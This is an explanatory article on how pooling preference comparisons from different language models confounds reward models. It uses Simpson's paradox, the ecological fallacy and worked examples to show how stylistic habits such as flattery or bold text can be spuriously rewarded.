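# Between-model confounding in pooled preference data and the rewards it inflates

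## How preference data are collected and who writes the answers

Preference data record which of two answers to the same question a person, or an AI system standing in for one, preferred. Developers of chat assistants use these data to train a reward model, which scores answers to questions, and then use the scores to train the assistant. Between-model confounding can distort these scores when different language models wrote the answers being compared. A stronger model wins more often because its content is better. If it also writes longer answers, flatters more or uses more bold text, a reward model trained on the pooled data can learn to score those habits highly, even though the answers won because of their content. How large this error can be depends on who wrote the answers, which varies greatly between datasets.

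### From a comparison to a score

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe each comparison as three draws: a prompt, which is the text a user sends to a language model; a pair of candidate answers, typically from language models; and a label for the better answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with models built by the AI company Anthropic, read two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one to continue with. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompt and see answers from "Model A" and "Model B". They can vote for either, for a tie or for "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk,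 Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which gives a ranking that can be broken into pairs.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that the log-odds of one item beating another equal the difference between their scores. For two answers y and y′ to a prompt x, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write it as

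P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

The function r is usually a language model that developers have altered to put out a single number. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, for instance, started from a small Llama model, trained it first on example answers and then on preference pairs. For each pair, with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, the training minimises the loss

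−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by two points, and 2.13 when the winner trails by two, so the pairs that the reward model gets wrong affect its training most. The formula doesn't take into account why an answer won. Bai and colleagues found that, for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the scores were a very good match for the win rates that the formula implies. But a score can predict winners accurately and still be based on the wrong features.

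The same equation has a second use, and later sections use both. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes them by what counts as a player, which is each language model in a leaderboard and each answer to a prompt in reward modelling. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, fit the leaderboard version, with one strength coefficient per language model and no information about the text of the answers. A reward model instead takes the text of an answer as input, without a label for who wrote it.

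Once fitted, the reward model replaces the judge. The assistant in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, give the usual objective: maximise the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's output has moved from that of a reference model. A larger β penalises this movement more heavily, but the penalty only partly restrains the assistant. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained an assistant against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models gave the assistant similar scores. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which means the assistant was by then being rewarded for quirks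 of that particular fit.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the score of answer y to prompt x, where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the assistant and the reference model give to that answer. Whatever distinguishes winning answers from losing ones therefore affects the assistant's training directly.

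### Who writes the answers

An answer's source model is the language model that wrote it. A pair of answers is a same-model pair if both have the same source model and a cross-model pair if their source models differ.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four different models at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt, so every pair is cross-model. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked a single model for several answers that "represent diverse values". Some datasets use no judge and instead always take the winning answer from a strong model and the losing one from a weak model. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a recent example, the DPO data for the open model OLMo 3.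 In 125,000 of its pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the winner and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the loser. These two models are from the same family and have 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Who wrote the compared answers | Who or what picked the winner | Pairs | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Four of 17 models per prompt | GPT-4, through scores | Cross-model | Cui and colleagues |
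| Chatbot Arena | Two models per vote, from a changing pool (over 50 by January 2024) | Visitors to the site | Cross-model | Chiang and colleagues |
| PRISM, first turn | Up to four of 21 models | 1,500 participants | Cross-model | Kirk and colleagues |
| PRISM, later turns | The top-rated model of the first turn, sampled twice | The same participants | Same-model | Kirk and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | One model, four answers | 3,603 annotators in five countries | Same-model | Zhang and colleagues |
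| HH-RLHF, base | One 52-billion-parameter model | Crowdworkers | Same-model, with rare exceptions | Bai and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, rejection-sampled | The same model, after a reward model had filtered its answers | Crowdworkers | Same-model, with rare exceptions | Bai and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, online | A succession of newer models, often several at once | Crowdworkers | Both kinds | Bai and colleagues |
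| Intel's orca_dpo_pairs | GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B | Nobody; GPT-4 always wins | Cross-model | Wang and colleagues |
| OLMo 3, strong–weak part | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | Nobody; the larger model always wins | Cross-model | Blank and colleagues |

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data, has three rows because its interface could show two replies from one model or from two, depending on the phase of the project. The base split has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from "red-teaming", in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. The rejection-sampled split has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons, for which an early reward model picked the best of usually 16 samples to show crowdworkers. Only the online split, with 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, routinely mixes models. The other two are roughly single-source, with rare exceptions from a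 few tests that compared models of different sizes and ended up in the training data.

In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, the model wrote three answers together under an instruction to be diverse, and the fourth was a default Llama answer without that instruction. Different instructions can affect style much as different models can, so first-turn pairs that include the default answer can have a similar confound even though one model wrote both answers.

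Chatbot Arena's pairs all compare answers from different models. Chiang and colleagues showed visitors models of similar strength more often, because close contests need more votes to settle. This narrows the typical gap in quality between the two answers but doesn't close it. The strong–weak sets instead deliberately pair a stronger model with a weaker one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed model size as a stand-in for quality in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They acknowledge that the smaller model will sometimes write the better answer, but the data still count that answer as the loser. As a result, any habit that separates the two models also separates winners from losers.

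### Why developers mix sources

Dataset builders most often cite variety as their reason for using several models. A reward model learns little from two nearly identical answers, and Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed for a good fit depends on both the margin between the answers and how well the comparisons link up the set of possible answers. Two answers from the same model tend to have a small margin. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that answers from the same model were closer in style and content than answers from different models, and that participants gave them closer ratings. Pools have grown accordingly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses 30 models from 12 families, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters.

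There is some evidence that mixing responses from many models improves performance. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on a dataset from many models with DPO on five datasets that each come from one pair of models, one strong and one weak. For the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the mixed data raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, while the single-pair datasets raised it by about 0.6 points on average.

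Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and found that their answers leaned towards the same secular and self-expressive values. A single model told to vary its answers gave better data for learning people's differing values than independent samples from the 21 models did. Movva and colleagues compared the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets and found that answers in PRISM differ more in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topic. So much of the variety a developer gains by mixing models is in style, which is also where between-model confounding causes harm.

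Human preference data are also expensive. In 2023 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2, data that Meta did not release. Cui and colleagues replaced human annotators with GPT-4. Geng and colleagues used no annotator at all. They started from the recipe for the open model Tülu 3, in which GPT-4o scored answers from a range of strong models at a cost of about $10,000. They used a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as winners and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's as losers, and the trained assistant matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report describes the same principle in its own preference data, where a completion is paired with a clearly worse one.

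Public votes are even cheaper because someone else has already collected them. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) released 33,000 conversations with votes. LMArena (2025), the same platform under its later name, added 140,000 from April to July 2025, and AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 53 models in that release. Visitors cast these votes on a site built to rank language models, so each vote compares answers from different models. Anyone who trains a reward model on the votes inherits that design, which may not suit reward modeling.

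### The source model as a confounder

A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so some or all of the link between them is not due to the cause. In preference data, the supposed cause is a feature of the answer, such as bold text, and the supposed effect is the answer being preferred. The model that wrote the answer influences both.

Suppose two models answer the same questions about home repairs. One gives sound advice with key phrases in bold, and the other gives poor advice in plain paragraphs. The judges care only about the advice, so they prefer the first model's answers. In the pooled data, answers with bold text win most of the time, and a reward model fitted to them may well learn to score bold text highly. An assistant trained on that reward model can then raise its score by putting phrases in bold, without improving its advice.

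Judges may like bold text for its own sake, in which case the pooled data overstate a real preference. Under some match-ups, pooling can even make a dislike of bold text look like a liking for it. Choosing the models at random for each prompt, as Cui and colleagues did, prevents one model from getting all the easy questions, but it does not remove the confounding, because each model's answers still reflect both its ability and its habits.

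Some dataset builders anticipated this confounding. Cui and colleagues warned of a spurious correlation between text style and quality, and they included models of several sizes from the same family so that one style would appear in both good and bad answers. This works to the extent that large and small models in a family write alike. If the larger models write longer as well as better answers, length and quality still rise together within the family. Kirk and colleagues instructed all 21 models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not confound the ratings. This limit does not address the differences in tone and refusals that Movva and colleagues later found in the same data.

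## Simpson's paradox and ecological inference in paired comparisons

The home-repair example is a case of a problem that statisticians described long before language models existed. The link between two things across a whole population can differ from the link within each group, and the link between group averages can differ from both. In preference data, the groups are source models. The pooled association is the link between a feature and winning across all pairs, regardless of which models wrote the answers. The within-model association is that link across answers by the same source model. The between-model association is the part of the pooled association that arises because models with more of the feature also win more.

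### Simpson's paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. It is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, though Pearson and Yule had noticed it around 1900.

Simpson's example has 52 patients. Of the 40 who received a treatment, 20 recovered, and of the 12 who did not, 6 recovered, so the treatment appears to make no difference. But both sexes did slightly better with it. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated ones (57%). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). The benefit disappears in the total because women recovered less often with or without treatment, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients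 but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the best-known real case. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page, breaks down the figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of men and 30% of women. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and men led by three or four percentage points in the other two. The totals differed so much because men and women applied to different departments. Just over half of the men applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. The page calculates that 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted if both sexes had spread their applications in the same way and each department's actual rates had stayed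 the same.

In preference data, the source model takes the place of the department, and winning takes the place of admission. A strong model is like a department that admits most applicants, since its answers tend to win whatever their style. If flattering answers come mostly from strong models, they'll win often for the same reason male applicants were often admitted.

People usually reserve the name "Simpson's paradox" for a reversed sign, where the pooled association is the opposite of the one in every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes this from a broader "amalgamation paradox", in which the pooled association is larger or smaller than in any of the groups. If a reward model learns a reversed sign, training pushes the assistant towards something that judges dislike. The assistant learns to overdo something judges do like when the sign is right but the effect is inflated.

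Inflation is probably much more common than reversal. It requires only that judges like the feature and that stronger models use more of it. A reversal requires that judges dislike the feature and that the stronger models' lead outweigh that dislike. In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, random tables showed a reversal no more than about 3% of the time. That figure doesn't predict the rate in preference data, because developers often change a model's style and improve its content in the same release, a tendency that random tables lack.

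### The ecological fallacy

A different error arises when a researcher draws conclusions about individuals from group averages alone. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to show how large this error can be. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals aged ten and over, but the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946 across the nine census regions.

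The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changed sign. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of native-born people, which gives an individual correlation of +0.118. Across the nine regions, the correlation was −0.619 because immigrants tended to live where illiteracy was low.

Later writers called this kind of mistake the ecological fallacy. More careful averaging doesn't correct it because, as Robinson pointed out, regional percentages don't determine the individual relationship. They give the share of people in a region who were foreign-born and the share who were illiterate, but not the share who were both. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) illustrates this with two artificial datasets of five groups each. The datasets have identical group averages, but the correlation inside every group is +0.87 in one and −0.87 in the other.

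A leaderboard that lists each model's rating next to its average answer length provides group-level data of the kind Robinson studied. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports a similar correlation from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. Across 116 models, the average use of bold text, lists and headers correlated with the model's rating at 0.60. This could happen because voters like formatting, or because better models happen to use more of it even though voters ignore it, and the paper says the correlation can't separate the two explanations. In individual votes, the association between bold text and winning fell by more than half after adjusting for the source model and other features of style.

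Coarser groups tend to inflate correlations more. Robinson found a correlation of 0.946 across nine regions but 0.773 across the 48 states. Likewise, a correlation across a handful of developers will usually look stronger than one across all of their models, but it is a less reliable guide to single answers.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found a correlation that reverses sign when language-model answers are averaged. They sampled 50,000 answers from a Llama 2 model after reinforcement learning and recorded each answer's reward and its log-probability under the same model before that training. The rank correlation between reward and log-probability was 0.38 across single answers, but the correlation was −0.93 across averages of large resampled collections of answers.

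The negative correlation follows from the training objective. After training, a model's log-probability for an answer is roughly the old model's log-probability plus a multiple of the reward, plus a constant. In any large sample from the trained model, this sum averages close to a fixed value. A sample with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log-probability under the old model, whatever the relationship across single answers. Only one source model wrote these answers, so the result isn't an example of between-model confounding, but it shows that a near-perfect correlation between averages over many thousands of answers can misrepresent the relationship across single answers.

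### A worked example with flattery

All of these errors occur in a single example with invented numbers. A strong model and a weak model answer the same prompts. When both answers flatter the user or neither does, the strong model leads by 1.5 log-odds and wins 82% of the time. Judges mildly dislike flattery, so flattering lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.4. The strong model flatters in 70% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, independently of each other.

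Out of 1,000 cross-model pairs, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Which answer flatters | Pairs | Log-odds that the flattering answer wins | Its win rate | Its wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong model's | 560 | 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 | 75% | 420 |
| Only the weak model's | 60 | −1.5 − 0.4 = −1.9 | 13% | 8 |
| Both | 140 | – | – | – |
| Neither | 240 | – | – | – |

In 620 of the pairs, exactly one answer flatters, and that answer wins 428 times (69%). Flattery lowered the answer's chance of winning in every one of these pairs, but it looks helpful because the strong model wrote the flattering answer in 560 of them.

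In same-model pairs, the strengths cancel out. If exactly one answer flatters, its log-odds of winning are −0.4, so it wins 40% of the time, whether the strong model or the weak one wrote the pair.

Now suppose that an analyst fits a regression to the cross-model pairs with the difference in flattery as its only input. The 380 pairs without a difference have no influence on the coefficient, so the best fit is the log-odds that correspond to a 69% win rate:

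ln(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ +0.80

The true value is −0.40. A reward model that detected only flattery in these answers would learn the same +0.80, and an assistant trained on it would flatter more, even though every judge in the example prefers less flattery. Adding the source model to the regression recovers the true value.

An analyst who had only the two models' averages would make an even larger error. The strong model flatters 50 percentage points more often, and its average lead is 1.3 log-odds, which is 1.5 minus the 0.2 it loses through the extra flattery. Dividing 1.3 by 0.5 gives an estimated flattery effect of +2.6 log-odds. The same judgments therefore yield estimates of −0.40 within each model, +0.80 from pooled pairs and +2.6 from model averages.

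According to *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025), averages give the right answer in problems like Robinson's only if people of the same kind have the same average outcomes in neighbourhoods with many and with few people of that kind. The equivalent condition here is that answers of the same kind, flattering or not, do equally well whether they come from the model that flatters often or the one that flatters rarely. In the example, answers of the same kind differ by the full 1.5 log-odds between the two models.

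### How the pooled slope combines the two associations

For a linear regression, there is an exact formula that connects these three numbers:

pooled slope = w × between-model slope + (1 − w) × within-model slope

The weight w is between 0 and 1, so the pooled slope always lies between the other two. *Elliptical Insights* derives this from the covariance of the whole sample, which is a weighted average of the covariances between and within groups. Robinson's 1950 paper already contained an equivalent identity for correlations.

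In cross-model pairs from two models, the weight is

w = D² / (D² + V)

where D is the difference between the models' average use of the feature, and V is the sum of the feature's variances within each model. In the flattery example, D is 0.5, so D² is 0.25. The variance of a yes-or-no feature is its frequency times one minus its frequency, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the strong model and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the weak one, so V is 0.37. The weight is 0.25 / 0.62, or about 40%, and the pooled slope is

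0.40 × 2.6 + 0.60 × (−0.4) ≈ +0.81.

The Bradley–Terry model isn't linear in win probabilities, so this only approximates the regression's +0.80, though here the approximation is very good.

The weight therefore depends on how consistent each model's habits are compared with how much the models differ. If the strong model always flattered and the weak one never did, V would be zero and w would be 1. The pooled slope would then equal the between-model slope, and no statistical adjustment could separate flattery from strength, because no pair would differ in one without differing in the other. If both models varied widely from answer to answer around similar averages, w would be close to zero.

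Two artificial maps in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) show how much the overall correlation depends on the share of variance that lies between groups. In the first map, the averages of three zones have a correlation of +0.99, but the correlation across all points is only +0.21, because just 13% of one variable's variance and 6% of the other's lies between zones. In the second, about 75% of each variable's variance lies between zones. The correlation is +0.63 inside the zones and −1.00 between their averages, and the overall correlation is −0.60. In preference data, a strong pattern in model averages therefore affects the pooled result only to the extent that answers differ between models.

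The choice of pairs also changes the weight, because only cross-model pairs include the difference between the two models. If half of the pairs in the flattery example were same-model pairs, split evenly between the two models, w would fall from 40% to 25% and the regression coefficient from +0.80 to +0.33. The apparent liking for flattery would disappear only if same-model pairs made up about three quarters of the data. With more than two models, the match-ups that supply the most pairs also get the most weight.

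Adding other features to the regression can also shift the weight. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) shows that the weights depend on the variance left in a variable after the regression accounts for the other inputs, and that these inputs can remove different amounts of variance between groups and within them. Suppose an analyst adds answer length to a pooled regression on bold text. If length explains most of the variation in bold text within each model but little of the difference between models, the new coefficient for bold text will depend more on between-model differences than the old one did. Controlling for length without controlling for the source model can therefore increase the confounding.

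### When pooling does no harm

The linear formula also gives the size of the error. The pooled slope differs from the true effect by

lead × D / (D² + V)

where the lead is the strong model's advantage in log-odds. In the example this is 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.62, or about 1.2. The error is zero if the two models are equally strong, and it is also zero if they use the feature equally often. With many models neither has to hold for each match-up. It is enough that the stronger model in a match-up uses more of the feature about as often, and by about as much, as it uses less. Cui and colleagues were aiming at something like this when they included large and small models from the same families.

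The table below gives the pooled Bradley–Terry coefficient for cross-model pairs under different assumptions.

| Strong model's lead | Flattery rates (strong, weak) | True effect of flattery | Win rate of the flattering answer | Pooled coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70%, 20% | −0.40 | 69% | +0.80 |
| 1.5 | 70%, 20% | 0 | 76% | +1.13 |
| 1.5 | 70%, 20% | +0.40 | 81% | +1.45 |
| 0.5 | 70%, 20% | −0.40 | 50% | +0.01 |
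| 0 | 70%, 20% | −0.40 | 40% | −0.40 |
| 1.5 | 45%, 45% | −0.40 | 44% | −0.24 |

If judges liked flattery a little, with a true effect of +0.40, the pooled estimate would be more than three times the true effect. Its sign would be correct, so an analyst couldn't detect the error from the sign. If judges didn't care about flattery, the pooled data would still show a strong preference for it.

The row with a lead of 0.5 is relevant to arenas that favour close contests, such as Chatbot Arena. At that lead, the strong model wins 62% of the time when both answers are equally flattering. This is a fairly close match, but the lead is still enough to hide the judges' dislike of flattery completely. Datasets that deliberately pair a strong model with a weak one have much larger leads, and therefore larger errors.

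In the last row, flattery is unrelated to strength, and the pooled coefficient has the right sign but is too small because of a peculiarity of log-odds. The flattering answer wins 75% of the time when the strong model wrote it and 13% when the weak model did. The two cases are now equally common, so the average is 44%, which has log-odds of −0.24. The shrinkage doesn't appear in percentage points. Flattery lowers an answer's win rate by 6 points on average, whether one calculates this separately for each model or from the pooled pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the general result that if a feature is equally common in every group, pooling cannot reverse an association. For most measures, pooling can't exaggerate or shrink the association either, but the log-odds ratio is an exception. This shrinkage is a fairly minor problem for a reward model, since the reward still has the right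 sign.

A within-model association may still differ from a feature's true effect. The two match in the flattery example only because the example assumes they do. In real data, a model may use more bold text in its more careful answers, and judges may prefer those answers for the care. Zilinskas and colleagues decline to call their estimates causal for reasons of this kind, even after accounting for the source model.

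### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Larger samples reduce random error but don't remove the bias from confounding. In the flattery example, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled coefficient runs from about +0.63 to +0.97 with 1,000 cross-model pairs, and from +0.78 to +0.82 with 100,000. The interval narrows around a positive value even though the true coefficient is negative.

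Adding new prompts doesn't remove the confounding if the same two models answer them. More consistent judges would make it worse. If they doubled both the strong model's lead and the penalty for flattery, the pooled coefficient on flattery would rise from +0.80 to +1.48. The usual check on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem. In new pairs from the same two models where exactly one answer flatters, always picking the flattering answer would be right 69% of the time, so flattery would appear to be a useful predictor.

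To correct the coefficient, the analyst needs information that separates the effect of flattery from the effect of model strength. A record of which model wrote each answer would provide it, as would pairs of answers from the same model or answers from additional models that are weak but flatter a lot. Collecting ten thousand more votes comparing the original two models, without recording which model wrote each answer, would not separate the two effects.

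## What a reward model learns when the source model predicts the winner

The regressions in the flattery example had a single input, but a reward model takes each whole answer as input, so it could in principle learn to recognise the better content that made the strong model win. For the simplest kind of preference data, an exact formula describes what it learns instead.

### The reward as a density ratio

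Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which the winning answer to a prompt x comes from one distribution, p₊(y|x), and the losing answer comes independently from another, p₋(y|x). The chance that the data contain a win for y over y′ is then proportional to p₊(y|x) p₋(y′|x), and the chance of the opposite result is proportional to p₊(y′|x) p₋(y|x). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the share of contests between these answers that y wins:

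ρ / (ρ + ρ′), where ρ = p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)

and ρ′ is the same ratio for y′. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log ρ as the score. A reward model that is flexible enough to represent this score will therefore learn it, given enough data. Statisticians call ρ a density ratio. Here it measures how much more common an answer is among winners than among losers.

Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can satisfy the independence condition on purpose by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. The strong–weak datasets, such as the OLMo 3 pairs, do this. The paper doesn't work out the reward for this case, but it follows directly from the theorem. If q_S and q_W are the strong and weak models' distributions over answers, the reward is

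r(x, y) = log( q_S(y|x) / q_W(y|x) ).

If both models are equally likely beforehand to have written y, this is the log-odds that the strong one did. The best possible reward model for such data is therefore a detector of the source model, and its formula doesn't include anyone's preferences.

If a yes-or-no habit is independent of everything else in the answer, its bonus is the difference between the two models' log-odds of showing it. With the flattery rates from the earlier example, 70% and 20%, a flattering answer scores 2.23 points more than a plain one, whatever judges think of flattery.

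### When the strong model only usually wins

Now let the strong model win with probability p, whatever the two answers contain. Pukdee and colleagues don't treat this case either, but their framework extends to it. There are two ways for y to beat y′. Either the strong model wrote y and won, which has probability p q_S(y|x) q_W(y′|x), or the weak model wrote y and won, which has probability (1 − p) q_W(y|x) q_S(y′|x). Swapping y and y′ gives the two ways for y′ to win. Dividing the chance that y wins by the total, and writing ρ for q_S/q_W, gives

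P(y beats y′ | x) = (pρ + (1 − p)ρ′) / (ρ + ρ′).

If p = 0.7, suppose one answer is nine times as likely to come from the strong model as from the weak one (ρ = 9), and the other is nine times as likely to come from the weak model (ρ′ = 1/9). The first answer wins with probability (6.3 + 0.033) / 9.11, or about 0.695. However recognisable it is, this probability can't exceed 0.7, because the strong model wins only 70% of the time.

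No Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this ceiling exactly. The first answer beats a neutral answer (ρ = 1) 66% of the time, and the neutral answer beats the second equally often. Each lead is 0.66 log-odds. Leads add in a Bradley–Terry model, so the first answer should beat the second by 1.33 log-odds, or 79% of the time, rather than 69.5%.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases training finds the scores whose predicted win probabilities have the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones, over the pairs in the data. They checked this on synthetic comparisons that broke the Bradley–Terry assumption. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to this best fit, but the win probabilities they implied were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the assumption held.

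The closest fit is still a source detector. If the reward model can give any answer any score, setting the derivative of the loss to zero yields

ρ = (F_S(r) − (1 − p)) / (p − F_W(r)),

where F_S(r) and F_W(r) are the average win probabilities that a score of r implies against the strong and the weak model's answers. A higher r increases the numerator and shrinks the denominator, so for any p above one half, answers with a higher ρ get a higher score. Suppose the strong model writes answers with ρ of 9, 1 and 1/9 in 45%, 50% and 5% of cases, and the weak model writes them in 5%, 50% and 45%. The fitted scores are then +0.51, 0 and −0.51. If the strong model always won, they would be +2.20, 0 and −2.20. The less reliable labels shrink the reward to about a quarter of its size but leave the order of the answers unchanged.

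Even when judges read the answers and respond to their content, the strong model's win rate can be fixed with respect to the features a reward model can detect. Suppose judges prefer correct advice and the strong model gives it more often, but the reward model can't tell correct advice from incorrect. If each model's correct answers look just like its incorrect ones, the strong model wins at the same rate whatever the detectable features are, and the formula applies to those features. For the earlier example with judges who don't care about flattery, it again gives the flattering answer a 76% win rate.

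### Why the reward model needs no label

A reward model can detect the source without seeing the models' names, because q_S/q_W depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer. Many weak clues can combine into a reliable one. Suppose that each of a set of independent habits appears in 60% of a strong model's answers and 40% of a weak model's. A single habit identifies the writer 60% of the time, but a majority vote over 25 habits is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 habits about 98%. Real habits are correlated, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but an answer of a few hundred words contains plenty of them, from favourite verbs to the way it opens a list.

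Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, anticipated this problem for reward models that learn to prefer GPT-4's answers to those of a smaller model. They argue that details such as specific verbs and response formats can dominate what the reward model learns. A later section examines whether reward models trained on ordinary preference data also recognise sources.

### How much of the ratio is quality

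One objection is that a strong model differs from a weak one mainly by being better. If the strong model answers correctly more often, correctness raises q_S/q_W, so a source detector will reward correctness along with style.

In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used as a reward the log of the ratio between the probabilities that two existing models assign to an answer. They tested 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward scores the verified better answer higher. The reward did little better than chance when the two models were about equally good, and it tended to improve as the gap between them widened. One pair, a preference-tuned model and its predecessor, scored 77.2 overall. It scored 60.5 on the harder chat comparisons, although the best conventional reward model from the same family scored no higher there.

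Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their strong–weak pairs by reading the answers. It chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. An assistant trained on its labels averaged 62.9 on the 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for one trained on labels that always favored the larger model. Labels based only on the source model were therefore about as useful as GPT-4o's.

The ratio therefore does reflect quality, but it weights each feature by how well that feature separates the two models, while a good reward would weight it by how much judges value it. Suppose the strong model answers correctly 80% of the time and the weak one 50%, and correctness is independent of flattery within each model. Correctness is then worth 1.39 points and flattery 2.23. A flattering wrong answer outscores a plain correct one by 0.85 points, which corresponds to a predicted 70% chance of winning, even if every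 judge would choose the correct answer.

Benchmark scores may not reveal that an assistant has become more flattering, because most of the 11 benchmarks test skills such as knowledge, mathematics and coding, where flattery does little harm. In a separate experiment by Geng and colleagues, a small but perfectly consistent difference in style drastically changed a model's behaviour. They varied only the number of bold section headers. When they trained a small Llama model with DPO to prefer answers with three headers to answers with two, its average rose from 5.9 headers per answer to 81.1. When both answers in each training pair had three headers, the average after training was 6.1.

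Geng and colleagues also prove, for a simple classifier, that learning from the difference between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. The teachers' errors must not align too closely with the student's existing errors, and training must stop before the student overfits to the teachers' errors. Random errors rarely align closely when there are many dimensions, but language models' errors aren't random, so the first condition is less safe to assume for them. For example, if the student already flatters users too much and the better teacher flatters more than the weaker one, the errors align.

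How much of the ratio reflects quality also depends on how similar the two models are in other respects. Xu and colleagues advise taking both from the same family, and Sun and van der Schaar reached a similar conclusion with trained reward models. They fine-tuned a small model on GPT-4's answers, then trained a reward model to prefer the small model's new answers to those it wrote before fine-tuning. This reward model did better than one that learned to prefer GPT-4's answers. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 judged the answers it selected better than those selected by a reward model trained on human preferences 42% of the time and worse 23% of the time, with the rest tied. On prompts that test helpfulness, GPT-4 judged them better 32% of the time and worse 38% of the time.

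Keeping to one family removes differences that have nothing to do with quality, but not habits that grow along with it.

### When a learned reward carries over to new answers

Mixing source models need not bias the reward if judges respond only to the texts and the reward model can detect everything that influences their choices. If those choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula, Pukdee and colleagues' results imply that a flexible enough reward model with enough data recovers the judge's scores, whichever models wrote the answers.

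Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference to list such conditions in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the judge's choice as the outcome. They want to predict how a judge would choose between answers that nobody has compared. Causal inference usually requires every possible treatment to have some chance of occurring. This is unrealistic for text, so they require it only of the features that affect the judge, such as correctness, tone and length. The table lists their conditions and applies them to data from several source models, a case their paper does not discuss.

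| Condition | Meaning | How mixed-source data can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded label is the choice that the judge would make between these two texts | A rule declares the larger model the winner, so there is no judge |
| Unconfoundedness | No unrecorded trait of the judges influences both which texts they see and what they prefer | Mixing models at random does not break it, but letting judges write their own prompts can |
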